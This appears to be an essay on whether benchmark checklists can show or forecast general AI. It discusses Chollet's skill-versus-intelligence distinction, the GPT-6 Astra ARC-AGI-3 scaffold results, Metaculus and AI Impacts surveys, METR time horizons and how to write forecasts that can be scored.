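François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, distinguished skill from intelligence in AI in 2019. As Krakauer summarises it, benchmarks measure skill, and a developer with enough training data can give a system skill without giving it any general ability to reason. On this view, intelligence is how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills. A checklist of coding, search and execution measures only the skills, so even a perfect score wouldn't settle whether the agent was intelligent in Chollet's sense.

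The *Nature* article disagrees. In a passage quoted by a commenter on Daily Nous, it says that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, but it is less reassuring for office work, where the rules change and the next task may be unlike anything in the training data. If the agent needs thousands of examples to learn each new system, someone has to produce them first.

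Chollet's distinction weakens the evidence claim more than the sufficiency claim. Developers might be able to train an agent in advance for nearly every kind of computer work, and its slow learning would then seldom show. But skills trained in advance also let so many non-general systems pass in the 80% case, which makes passing weaker evidence of general intelligence.

### Do the tests measure what they are named after?

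The arithmetic so far depends on the tests being sound. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences with the help of 29 experts, and concluded that very few test ability rigorously. According to Zhu, the review found that only 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% reported margins of error or statistical tests when comparing models.

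Poor validity weakens the evidence from a fail as well as from a pass. Suppose that faulty tests cut a general system's chance of passing from 95% to 70%, while other systems still pass 20% of the time. If an observer is 10% confident that a system is general, a pass then raises that confidence to 28% instead of 35%, and a fail lowers it to 4% instead of below 1%. A list-maker who wants to rule systems out therefore has as much reason to fix unfair tests as easy ones.

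Zhu shows that two reasonable checks of validity can disagree. In the first, the four work-related benchmarks did not have a factor of their own. In the second, several factors predicted scores on those benchmarks slightly better than a single average did, explaining about 81% of the variation instead of 77%, although this advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. A single intelligence score therefore captures most of the differences between models but probably misses something, which is a modest argument for keeping separate items on a checklist.

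Both checks compare benchmarks only with one another. As Zhu acknowledges, they leave open whether a high scorer would do well at real professional work. The best check for an employer would be to give several agents with different scores the same month of work and see whether the scores predicted which did it well.

### Uneven ability

In One Useful Thing, Mollick describes one of his November 2026 trials of Claude Fable 5.2, in which he told it to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. This job ought to suit a system with a completed checklist. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about park and water projects before they go out to bid. It then read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues.

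Mollick, who judges business plans for a living, would have been impressed to get this work from a team of MBA students. But he stopped the trial before launch. He worried that the business would take people's money and give them little in return, and the model's work relied on the assumption that certain systems that didn't yet exist would be easy to set up. He concluded that if AGI means running a business consistently and independently, it probably isn't here.

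A defender of the *Nature* paper could reply that people are uneven too, and that no individual can do every cognitive task. That is a fair answer to anyone who demands perfection, but a checklist is harder to interpret for an AI because human unevenness is more familiar. An employer can guess from a bookkeeper's qualifications that he can also book a train, take a phone message and notice when an invoice is for the wrong company. She has much less experience of which abilities go together in an AI, so she can't infer its untested abilities as confidently.

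*AGI is Here*, a forum post from February 2026, shows how easily a checklist can hide gaps in a model's abilities. Its author listed what he would have expected AGI to do in 2018: think, plan, achieve goals, and attempt most tasks a human can. He decided that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 met the first three criteria and came close enough on the fourth to count as "minimum viable AGI". He set no tests or pass marks, and a model can attempt a task and still fail at it. One reader replied that the models were being judged on coding, their strongest skill, and were much less competent at other work. The author later told readers to take the post as a report of his own judgement, not a rigorous argument.

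### Is there a milestone to reach?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AGI isn't a milestone, because nothing in particular would follow from reaching it. The Manhattan Project had a milestone, because everyone could see whether the bomb had exploded, and its use had immediate consequences. General AI would have no such moment, and firms would still need to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise their work, which took decades with electricity and computers.

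They also see a problem with any definition of AGI. People care about AGI because of its effects on the world, but a test can examine only the system, and the effects depend heavily on how people use it. They therefore think nobody could tell on the day of release whether a system was AGI in the sense people care about.

This is a good argument against treating a completed checklist as an event, but a weaker one against having a checklist. A driving test also draws an arbitrary line through a range of abilities, and it is useful because it supports a specific decision. For example, Business Standard reports that OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's most dangerous cybersecurity abilities to a small group of vetted users after the model crossed the "Critical" threshold in the company's safety framework. OpenAI needed a threshold for a particular ability to do this, but it didn't need to decide whether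 Astra was AGI.

### GPT-6 Astra and the claims of 2026

Several people said in 2026 that AGI had arrived or nearly arrived, but they meant different things by it. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said in March that it had been achieved. According to R&D World, his standard was an agent that could create an app briefly worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said earlier in the year that he was "70 to 80% there". He expected that within a couple of years an AI would be able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

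| When | Who | Standard | Would a completed checklist meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Sequoia | Can figure things out | Probably, if the whole jobs are hard enough |
| February | Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks | Broad competence, comparable to individual people | Partly, since it also covers creative work and conversation |
| February | *AGI is Here* | Can think, plan, achieve goals and attempt most human tasks | Mostly |
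| March | Huang | Can create an app briefly worth $1 billion | No, since that depends on customers |
| September | Brockman | Can do almost any intellectual task on a computer | Only if the tests cover taste and judgement too |

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Brockman went further, predicting that people would look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He added, "I think it might be about this model". Business Standard notes that OpenAI made no such formal claim in its launch materials.

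The result that attracted the most attention came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, discover what counts as winning and plan how to achieve it. People have solved every game in the set. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so the benchmark measures both whether a player succeeds and how many actions it needs.

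ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can work out a goal and learn unfamiliar rules, which coding, search and execution tests usually leave out. An office manager might tell her agent to buy phone plans, but a player in ARC-AGI-3 isn't told the goal. Practice on common office programs can be enough for an agent to pass an execution test, but it won't teach the agent the rules of an unfamiliar game.

Earlier models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3, which uses games that ordinary people can learn. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%, even though it got over 90% on BrowseComp, a search benchmark. This is some of the best evidence that non-general systems can pass parts of the checklist.

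Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard scaffold, where a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, a scaffold that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard scaffold. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW points out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, and admits that it had made the same mistake.

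The two headline scores also come from different settings for how hard the model reasons. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. Across all six settings, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard scaffold but never fell below 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. For these games, keeping its earlier reasoning helped Astra far more than reasoning harder.

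Live Science reports that a draft for journalists gave Astra's score as 98.6%, but that the figure was 99.9% by the launch. Two Stanford researchers saw the changes in OpenAI's published figures as a sign that the company was repeatedly rerunning tests to find the highest score. However, ARC Prize's results include both numbers, at different reasoning settings, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the higher one. That would still be selective, but it changes little.

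The standard scaffold score is better for comparing models, because every company's model gets the same help. The Provider Adapter score is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard scaffold, and on that view Astra fell well short.

ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI despite its score of 99.9% on the benchmark, because the games are closed, with fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most of the world. It had said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score wouldn't be proof of AGI, so it didn't change its standard in response to the result.

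The result still gives considerable support to people who think general AI is close. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way. The scored games weren't public, so it is hard to argue that Astra had memorised them. At least one sceptical prediction, that AI would need far more trial and error than people in an unfamiliar setting, was wrong for games like these.

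But the benchmark counts only the actions Astra took inside each game, not the training beforehand, which might have included many similar games, since anyone can play the public ones. A sceptic can reasonably say that Chollet's question about efficiency is still open.

A sceptic can also point to Astra's other scores. Live Science reports that the model got 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows that span several applications. That is hard to reconcile with being able to do almost any intellectual task on a computer. Astra tied with Sol at 61 on Artificial Analysis' overall index, and did worse than Sol on tests of customer service and long documents. If one underlying ability governed all these scores, whatever produced the leap on ARC-AGI-3 should have raised most of them. Astra made a similar leap on Terminal-Bench Science, so the improvement wasn't confined to games,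 but it was far from general.

An observer can combine these results as at the start of this section. Suppose she is initially 10% confident that Astra is general, and thinks a general system has a 95% chance of doing this well on ARC-AGI-3 and a non-general one a 30% chance. That result alone raises her confidence to about 26%. If she also thinks a general system has only a 20% chance of scoring as low as 41.4% on AutomationBench, and a non-general one an 80% chance, her confidence then falls to about 8%, slightly below the initial 10%.

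All four of those percentages are guesses, and people who disagree about Astra mostly disagree about numbers like these. Someone who thinks many competent office workers would also do badly on AutomationBench would give the low score little weight and stay near 26%. Testing some office workers on the same workflows would help settle that disagreement.

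## Using the list to forecast general AI

A checklist becomes a forecast when someone gives each item a date and a probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks an agent has a 70% chance of reaching the pass mark in coding by the end of 2030, and the same chance in search and in execution. The chance that it passes all three by then depends on how much the failures overlap. It lies between 10% and 70%, and is about 34% if the items are independent.

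The true figure is probably above 34%, because better models tend to raise all the scores together. Suppose AI progress has a 60% chance of staying fast, in which case each item has a 95% chance, and a 40% chance of slowing down, in which case each item has a 32.5% chance. Each item still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of all three is now 53%.

This is not yet a forecast of general AI, since the list may leave out something essential. The forecaster also has to multiply by the chance that a system with all three abilities lacks nothing else that matters. To get a date, she repeats the calculation for each year and finds the year in which the answer passes 50%. The chances for single items in this table are invented:

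| By the end of | Each item | All three, if independent | General AI, if the list is 80% likely to be complete | General AI, if it is 50% likely to be complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 13% | 10% | 6% |
| 2030 | 70% | 34% | 27% | 17% |
| 2032 | 85% | 61% | 49% | 31% |
| 2035 | 95% | 86% | 69% | 43% |

Each item has a 50% chance of being achieved by 2028, but the chance of achieving all three doesn't reach 50% until about 2031. The chance of general AI reaches 50% just after 2032 if the list is 80% likely to be complete. If the list is only 50% likely to be complete, the chance of general AI never exceeds 50%, however good agents become at coding, search and execution.

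Two people could therefore agree about every benchmark and still disagree by decades about when general AI will arrive. Something like this seems to happen in practice. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted the year's results about equally well, and the later group's slight advantage wasn't statistically significant. A good record of predicting benchmarks a year ahead is little help in deciding whose date for general AI to believe.

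A fixed guess about whether the list is complete is too pessimistic in the long run, because researchers are also working on the missing abilities. Someone who suspects that long-term memory is missing should add it to the list with its own dates, and use the guess only for gaps that nobody has named.

### Four conditions on Metaculus

People have been putting dates on one checklist for general AI since January 2020, in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Metaculus is a website that collects forecasts from anyone who wants to make one, and about 1,800 people have answered this question. In an early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a single system has to do four things:

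- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by typing to both
- score at least 90% on a Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The jug didn't fit in the box because it was too tall"
- do as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from pictures of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
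- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with less than the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be unified, so that it can, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game. This requirement is meant to exclude four specialised programs packaged as one. The question resolves when somebody demonstrates such a system, or when a developer credibly says it has one. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

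This checklist differs from coding, search and execution because none of its conditions involves searching the web or using office software, but its history is still instructive. The 2020 to 2023 dates below come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026*, and the later ones from copies of the site. The right-hand column covers a separate Metaculus question about a more demanding "general AI".

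| When | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| Mid-2022 | October 2042 | – |
| Mid-2023 | January 2026 | – |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 (probable date of the copy) | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, from April 2027 to August 2028, while scores rose on almost every benchmark. The passage of time could account for 11 of those months. If forecasters think the event has the same chance of happening in each month that it hasn't yet happened, the median always stays the same distance away. It was 20 months away in August 2025, so by July 2026 it would have moved to March 2028. The remaining five months need another explanation.

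The system might exist long before anyone shows that it meets all four conditions. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 LessWrong post, argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. The Loebner contest has not run since 2019, and a company with a strong model has little reason to organise a replacement or to spend weeks on an old video game.

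The other question also suggests that forecasters hadn't become more pessimistic about AI in general. Between November 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast for the more demanding general AI moved earlier by eight months, while the one for weakly general AI moved later by nine months.

By the autumn both Metaculus medians had moved earlier, to 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. In the meantime GPT-6 Astra had learned the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 with fewer actions than most people need, which is directly relevant to the *Montezuma's Revenge* condition. That result may have changed forecasters' minds, but this is only a guess.

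The middle half of the October forecasts for weakly general AI runs from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. If the copy does date from late October, forecasters were giving about a quarter of their probability to dates that had already passed. This may not be a mistake, because the question resolves to the day the system was first publicly described, even if the judges decide much later that it qualifies. Some forecasters may think a qualifying system already exists.

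Anyone writing a checklist forecast should say whether the date is when the system comes out or when somebody tests it, because the two could be years apart.

### Every task and every occupation

The research project AI Impacts has been surveying AI researchers about human-level AI since 2016. It defines two milestones for these surveys. High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided AI can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

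An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The second milestone should come no later than the first, but researchers put it decades later:

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

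The gap has halved in two years but is still longer than most careers. The latest dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026. The earlier dates for occupations come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

The researchers who run the surveys can't fully explain why the forecasts for "every task" and "every occupation" differ. A passage about the 2023 results, quoted by thezvi in *AI Impacts Survey*, reads, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." The researchers suggest that the wording of the questions may be responsible. Perhaps respondents expect people to keep machines out of some jobs, such as the priesthood, although the definition covers only whether the machines could be built. Or perhaps "every occupation" makes them think of specific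 jobs, such as midwife or plumber, while "every task" remains abstract.

If the wording is the cause, the same thing could happen with a checklist. A forecaster might give a 50% chance to "agents that can do most computer work by 2030" but only 30% to reliable execution, which that work requires. These forecasts are inconsistent, because the chance of meeting the whole list can't be higher than the chance of meeting any single item. Asking for both numbers is an easy way to find the inconsistency.

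The sample is also less authoritative than its size suggests. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses, got replies from about 10%, and analysed 1,580 responses. Its team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the conferences it recruited from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns of a possible bias in the other direction, because people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it.

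The answers also date from December 2024. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026. Mathematicians haven't formally validated the proof yet, which could take years, but 2054 already looks much too late.

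Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer survey, from April and May 2026, in which the median expert still gave a late date for general AI, 2050. The survey used a demanding definition. According to Lee's summary in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), the system has to beat a top-10% professional at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost. Someone using Mollick's less demanding definition could reasonably choose a much earlier date without being any more optimistic about AI.

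### METR's time horizon

An item on a checklist changes only once, from fail to pass, so a checklist can stay the same for years while agents improve. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses a measure that can change with every new model. This measure, called the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

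To calculate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and runs an agent on the same tasks. It then fits a curve, which can be written like this:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours and a *b* of 0.86 has an 88% chance of completing a one-hour task, 80% for a two-hour task, 50% for a ten-hour task, and 23% for a forty-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore only two hours, so forecasters have to specify which horizon they mean.

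METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with this increase.

Horizons can grow this quickly even when accuracy improves slowly. If an agent never repairs its mistakes, halving its error rate per step doubles the length of the jobs it can complete half the time. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a job of 69 steps. At 99.5% the job can be 138 steps long, and at 99.9% about 690.

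The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's January figures give about 196 days for the period since 2019, but 89 days for the period since 2024. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are about four months. A working year is about 250 working days, or about eight doublings from a single day. Eight doublings would take 4.7 years at seven months each, 2.7 years at four months each, and just under two years at 89 days each.

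Sequoia's January essay, which declared that AGI had arrived, used a doubling time of seven months to predict that agents would reliably do a day's work by 2028, a year's work by 2034 and a century's work by 2037. The prediction relies on a 50% horizon, the length of task that agents complete half the time, so it doesn't show when they will work reliably. Reliable work would come later than these dates suggest, but the slow doubling time already makes the dates later, which partly offsets the error.

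However, a time horizon with a constant doubling time never reaches general AI, as METR points out in an appendix to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. If a general AI can complete every task that human experts can, at a given success rate, then no task is too long for it and its horizon at that rate is infinite. A horizon that doubles every four months gets very long but stays finite. To become infinite by some date, a horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially.

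For example, if one doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. If each takes 5% less, they take 80 months. The difference between 5% and 10% would be hard to detect in a few noisy measurements, but it moves the forecast date by more than three years. A forecaster can instead choose a finite target, such as a month of work, but must then argue that an agent with that horizon would be general, which again requires guessing whether the list is complete.

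Her argument would have to address the fact that METR's tasks are mostly about software. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on them. Its successor Opus 4.8 completed only a fifth of the desktop jobs in OSWorld 2.0, whose median job takes a person about 1.6 hours. The two tests differ in scoring and scaffold, so the comparison is rough. In the Remote Labor Index, the time a freelance project took a person hardly predicted whether an agent could do it, so a horizon has no clear meaning for that kind of work.

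METR has also warned since May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, so the tasks can't show whether stronger models are still on the trend. METR needs longer tasks, but timing skilled people on month-long projects is slow and expensive.

A time horizon is most useful for forecasting when AI will pass the coding item, because whoever writes the list can set the pass mark as a task length. It is much weaker evidence of when AI will pass the search and execution items.

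### Trends or jumps?

shash42, whose list of missing capabilities appeared earlier, doesn't think trends can date general AI at all. In his view, AI progress is not a smooth exponential. Researchers find out how to train a capability, scores on the relevant benchmarks jump, and then the field is stuck at the next wall. The size of a jump says little about when the next one will come, because nobody can predict when researchers will work out how to train something they can't yet train. He still thinks it is useful to list the remaining capabilities, so that people can form their own views about each one.

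ARC-AGI-3 looks like a good example of such a jump. In ARC Prize's standard scaffold, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. About 55 of the 62 percentage points gained came with the last model.

But percentages exaggerate jumps in the middle of the scale. Todd says he made forecasting mistakes because he didn't appreciate that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. For scores that approach 100%, odds are a better way to compare steps. The odds are the score divided by what remains, so 62.7% is 62.7 to 37.3, or about 1.7 to 1. The odds were about 1 to 232 for GPT-5.5 and about 1 to 12 for Sol. They rose by a factor of about 20 from GPT-5.5 to Sol, and again from Sol to Astra.

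The scores didn't jump suddenly on this scale. Someone who saw the first two and multiplied the odds by the same factor again would have predicted about 62% for the next model. Three scores chosen after the fact can't establish a trend, and this method can't predict when the next model will be released. But the scores do show that a large rise on a benchmark isn't in itself evidence that progress stalled and then a breakthrough restarted it.

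Recent forecasts also give some reason to doubt that trends are useless. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters on the same panel expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Todd's forecast of about six hours seems to be on track.

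Todd says his forecasts were too slow partly because he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he aimed about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Continuing the new trend would have been more accurate. He has argued for years that general AI could come by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to examine, so his account isn't neutral. But he also reports a forecast that may prove too high, for AI companies' revenue, and notes that he and most others correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far.

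The change of trend in 2024 supports shash42's view, though. Forecasters couldn't tell from the older data that progress was about to speed up, and they then took more than a year to be confident that it had.

His argument is strongest for abilities that have shown no progress. On the ten-ability list that AI Frontiers uses, GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5, released 29 months later, scored 57%. A straight line through those two scores reaches 100% in early 2029. But both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, so the same method gives no date for that ability, even though an overall score of 100% requires it.

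A forecaster can reasonably extrapolate coding scores, which are well above zero and have risen steadily. For an item on which every system scores near zero, she should spread her probability over many years and say what would change her mind. The forecast for the whole list can be no more precise than the forecast for its least predictable item.

### Does coding bring the rest?

The calculations so far treat the items equally, but coding may deserve the most attention because AI research consists largely of writing and running programs. If an agent can do that work, research speeds up and the other abilities arrive sooner. For example, if the remaining abilities would take another six years at today's pace, and a pass in coding doubled that pace, they would take three years.

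Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees broadly agreed that agents would get better at coding and mathematics and eventually at developing AI, moving from assistants to autonomous developers. They disagreed about what would happen after that.

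Anthropic's figures suggest that the first part is under way. The company says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. It also says that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Nobody outside the company has checked either number, and the second is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

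Even if both figures are right, they don't show that research has become much faster. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74), and the six years of remaining work would take about 4.4 years. To double the pace by removing work, Claude would have to remove half of it. As one would expect from this arithmetic, Anthropic reported in a September 2026 system card that it had not seen a sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

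The share of code is an even poorer guide to speed, because writing code may not be what slows researchers down. They also have to decide which experiments to run, wait for computing time and interpret the results. As an earlier section described, a large rise in coding activity outside the AI companies led to a much smaller rise in software releases.

Two other works from 2026 suggest the same conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) argue that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is still weak. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. The sample is very small, but the agents succeeded at the coding and failed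 at the research, and the coding-first argument depends on the step from one to the other.

A defender could reply that the share was below 1% six months before it reached 26%. If it reached 80%, the same arithmetic would make research five times as fast as it was before automation, because each additional point removes a larger fraction of the remaining work. But the last tasks to be automated will probably be the hardest, including choosing the questions, so the early trend may not predict the later one.

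It makes sense to make the checklist's other forecasts depend on coding. The forecaster gives two probabilities for reliable execution by 2030, one assuming that an agent passes the coding item by 2027 and one assuming that none does. If they are 75% and 40%, she thinks coding matters a great deal, and others can check her forecasts.

However, the most important pass might not show up in public tests. In Field's interviews, 17 of the 25 researchers expected AI companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. A company could pass the coding item months before anyone outside knew, and the other items would then seem to outsiders to follow unusually quickly.

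### Writing a forecast that somebody can score

The last of the nine predictions in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* is "AGI 2027", which the report doesn't define. Lee points out that it isn't clear how anyone will score it in a year. This is a pity, because Benaich is one of the few forecasters who publicly scores his own predictions every year. Of the previous year's ten, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, so his success rate is 20% or 70%, depending on whether the partly right ones count. When a prediction has several conditions, he scores it on all of them, and a checklist forecast needs to be scored the same way.

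Precise numbers don't guarantee that anyone can score a forecast. A commenter on *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI* gave about a 20% chance that, by January 2027, AI would make OpenAI's researchers at least as productive as if they worked ten times faster. The forecast has a date, a probability and a threshold, but checking it would require knowing how productive the same researchers would have been without advanced AI.

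*Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities* recommends defining specific capabilities on the path to general AI and using them to calibrate forecasts. With the tests from the earlier sections, such a forecast might look like this. All the probabilities are invented:

| Item | Test and pass mark | By end of 2027 | By end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Completes 80% of 50 unpublished programming tasks, and experienced developers would accept most of the work | 60% | 85% |
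| Search | Answers 80% of 100 questions about the previous three months, with sources that support the answers, and reaches the same mark on ten reports | 55% | 80% |
| Execution | Succeeds in all eight runs on 80% of 50 office jobs, without seriously exceeding its limits | 30% | 65% |
| Whole jobs | Completes 80% of 50 mixed jobs, in the scaffold that passed the other items | 25% | 55% |
| All four | One system passes everything above | 20% | 50% |
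| General AI | Three named judges agree that the system meets Mollick's definition | 8% | 30% |

The last two rows give the completeness guess, the chance that a system passing all four items would be general. This forecaster puts it at 40% for a system that passes by the end of 2027 (8 divided by 20) and at 60% for 2029. A reader who disagrees with her can tell whether they disagree about the tests or about what the tests leave out.

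The forecaster should also name in advance who will write, run and pay for the tests, or the items may stay unmeasured, like the Turing test on Metaculus. If she relies on a public benchmark, she needs a substitute in case its makers change it or people stop trusting it, as happened with SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. She should publish the pass marks before the results come in and not change them afterwards.

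A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between each probability and the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, so lower scores are better. Suppose that by the end of 2027 agents have passed coding and search but not execution or whole jobs. The forecaster's four scores are then 0.16, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.06, an average of about 0.13. Someone who had said 50% for everything would have scored 0.25. It takes several years of results to show much skill, particularly because the items tend to pass or fail together.

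The tests need held-out material that neither the developer nor the forecaster has seen. For the four items, an outsider can write new tasks after the developer has released the model. A sealed list can test the completeness guess, which otherwise has no test until the judges vote. Before making the forecast, the list-maker asks someone else to list ten kinds of computer work that the checklist doesn't mention, such as negotiating a refund by email or training a new colleague in a video call, and to seal the list. When an agent passes all four items, she opens the sealed list and tries the agent on all ten. If it fails seven of them, her 40% was probably too high, and those seven are candidates for a new item in the next version of the checklist.
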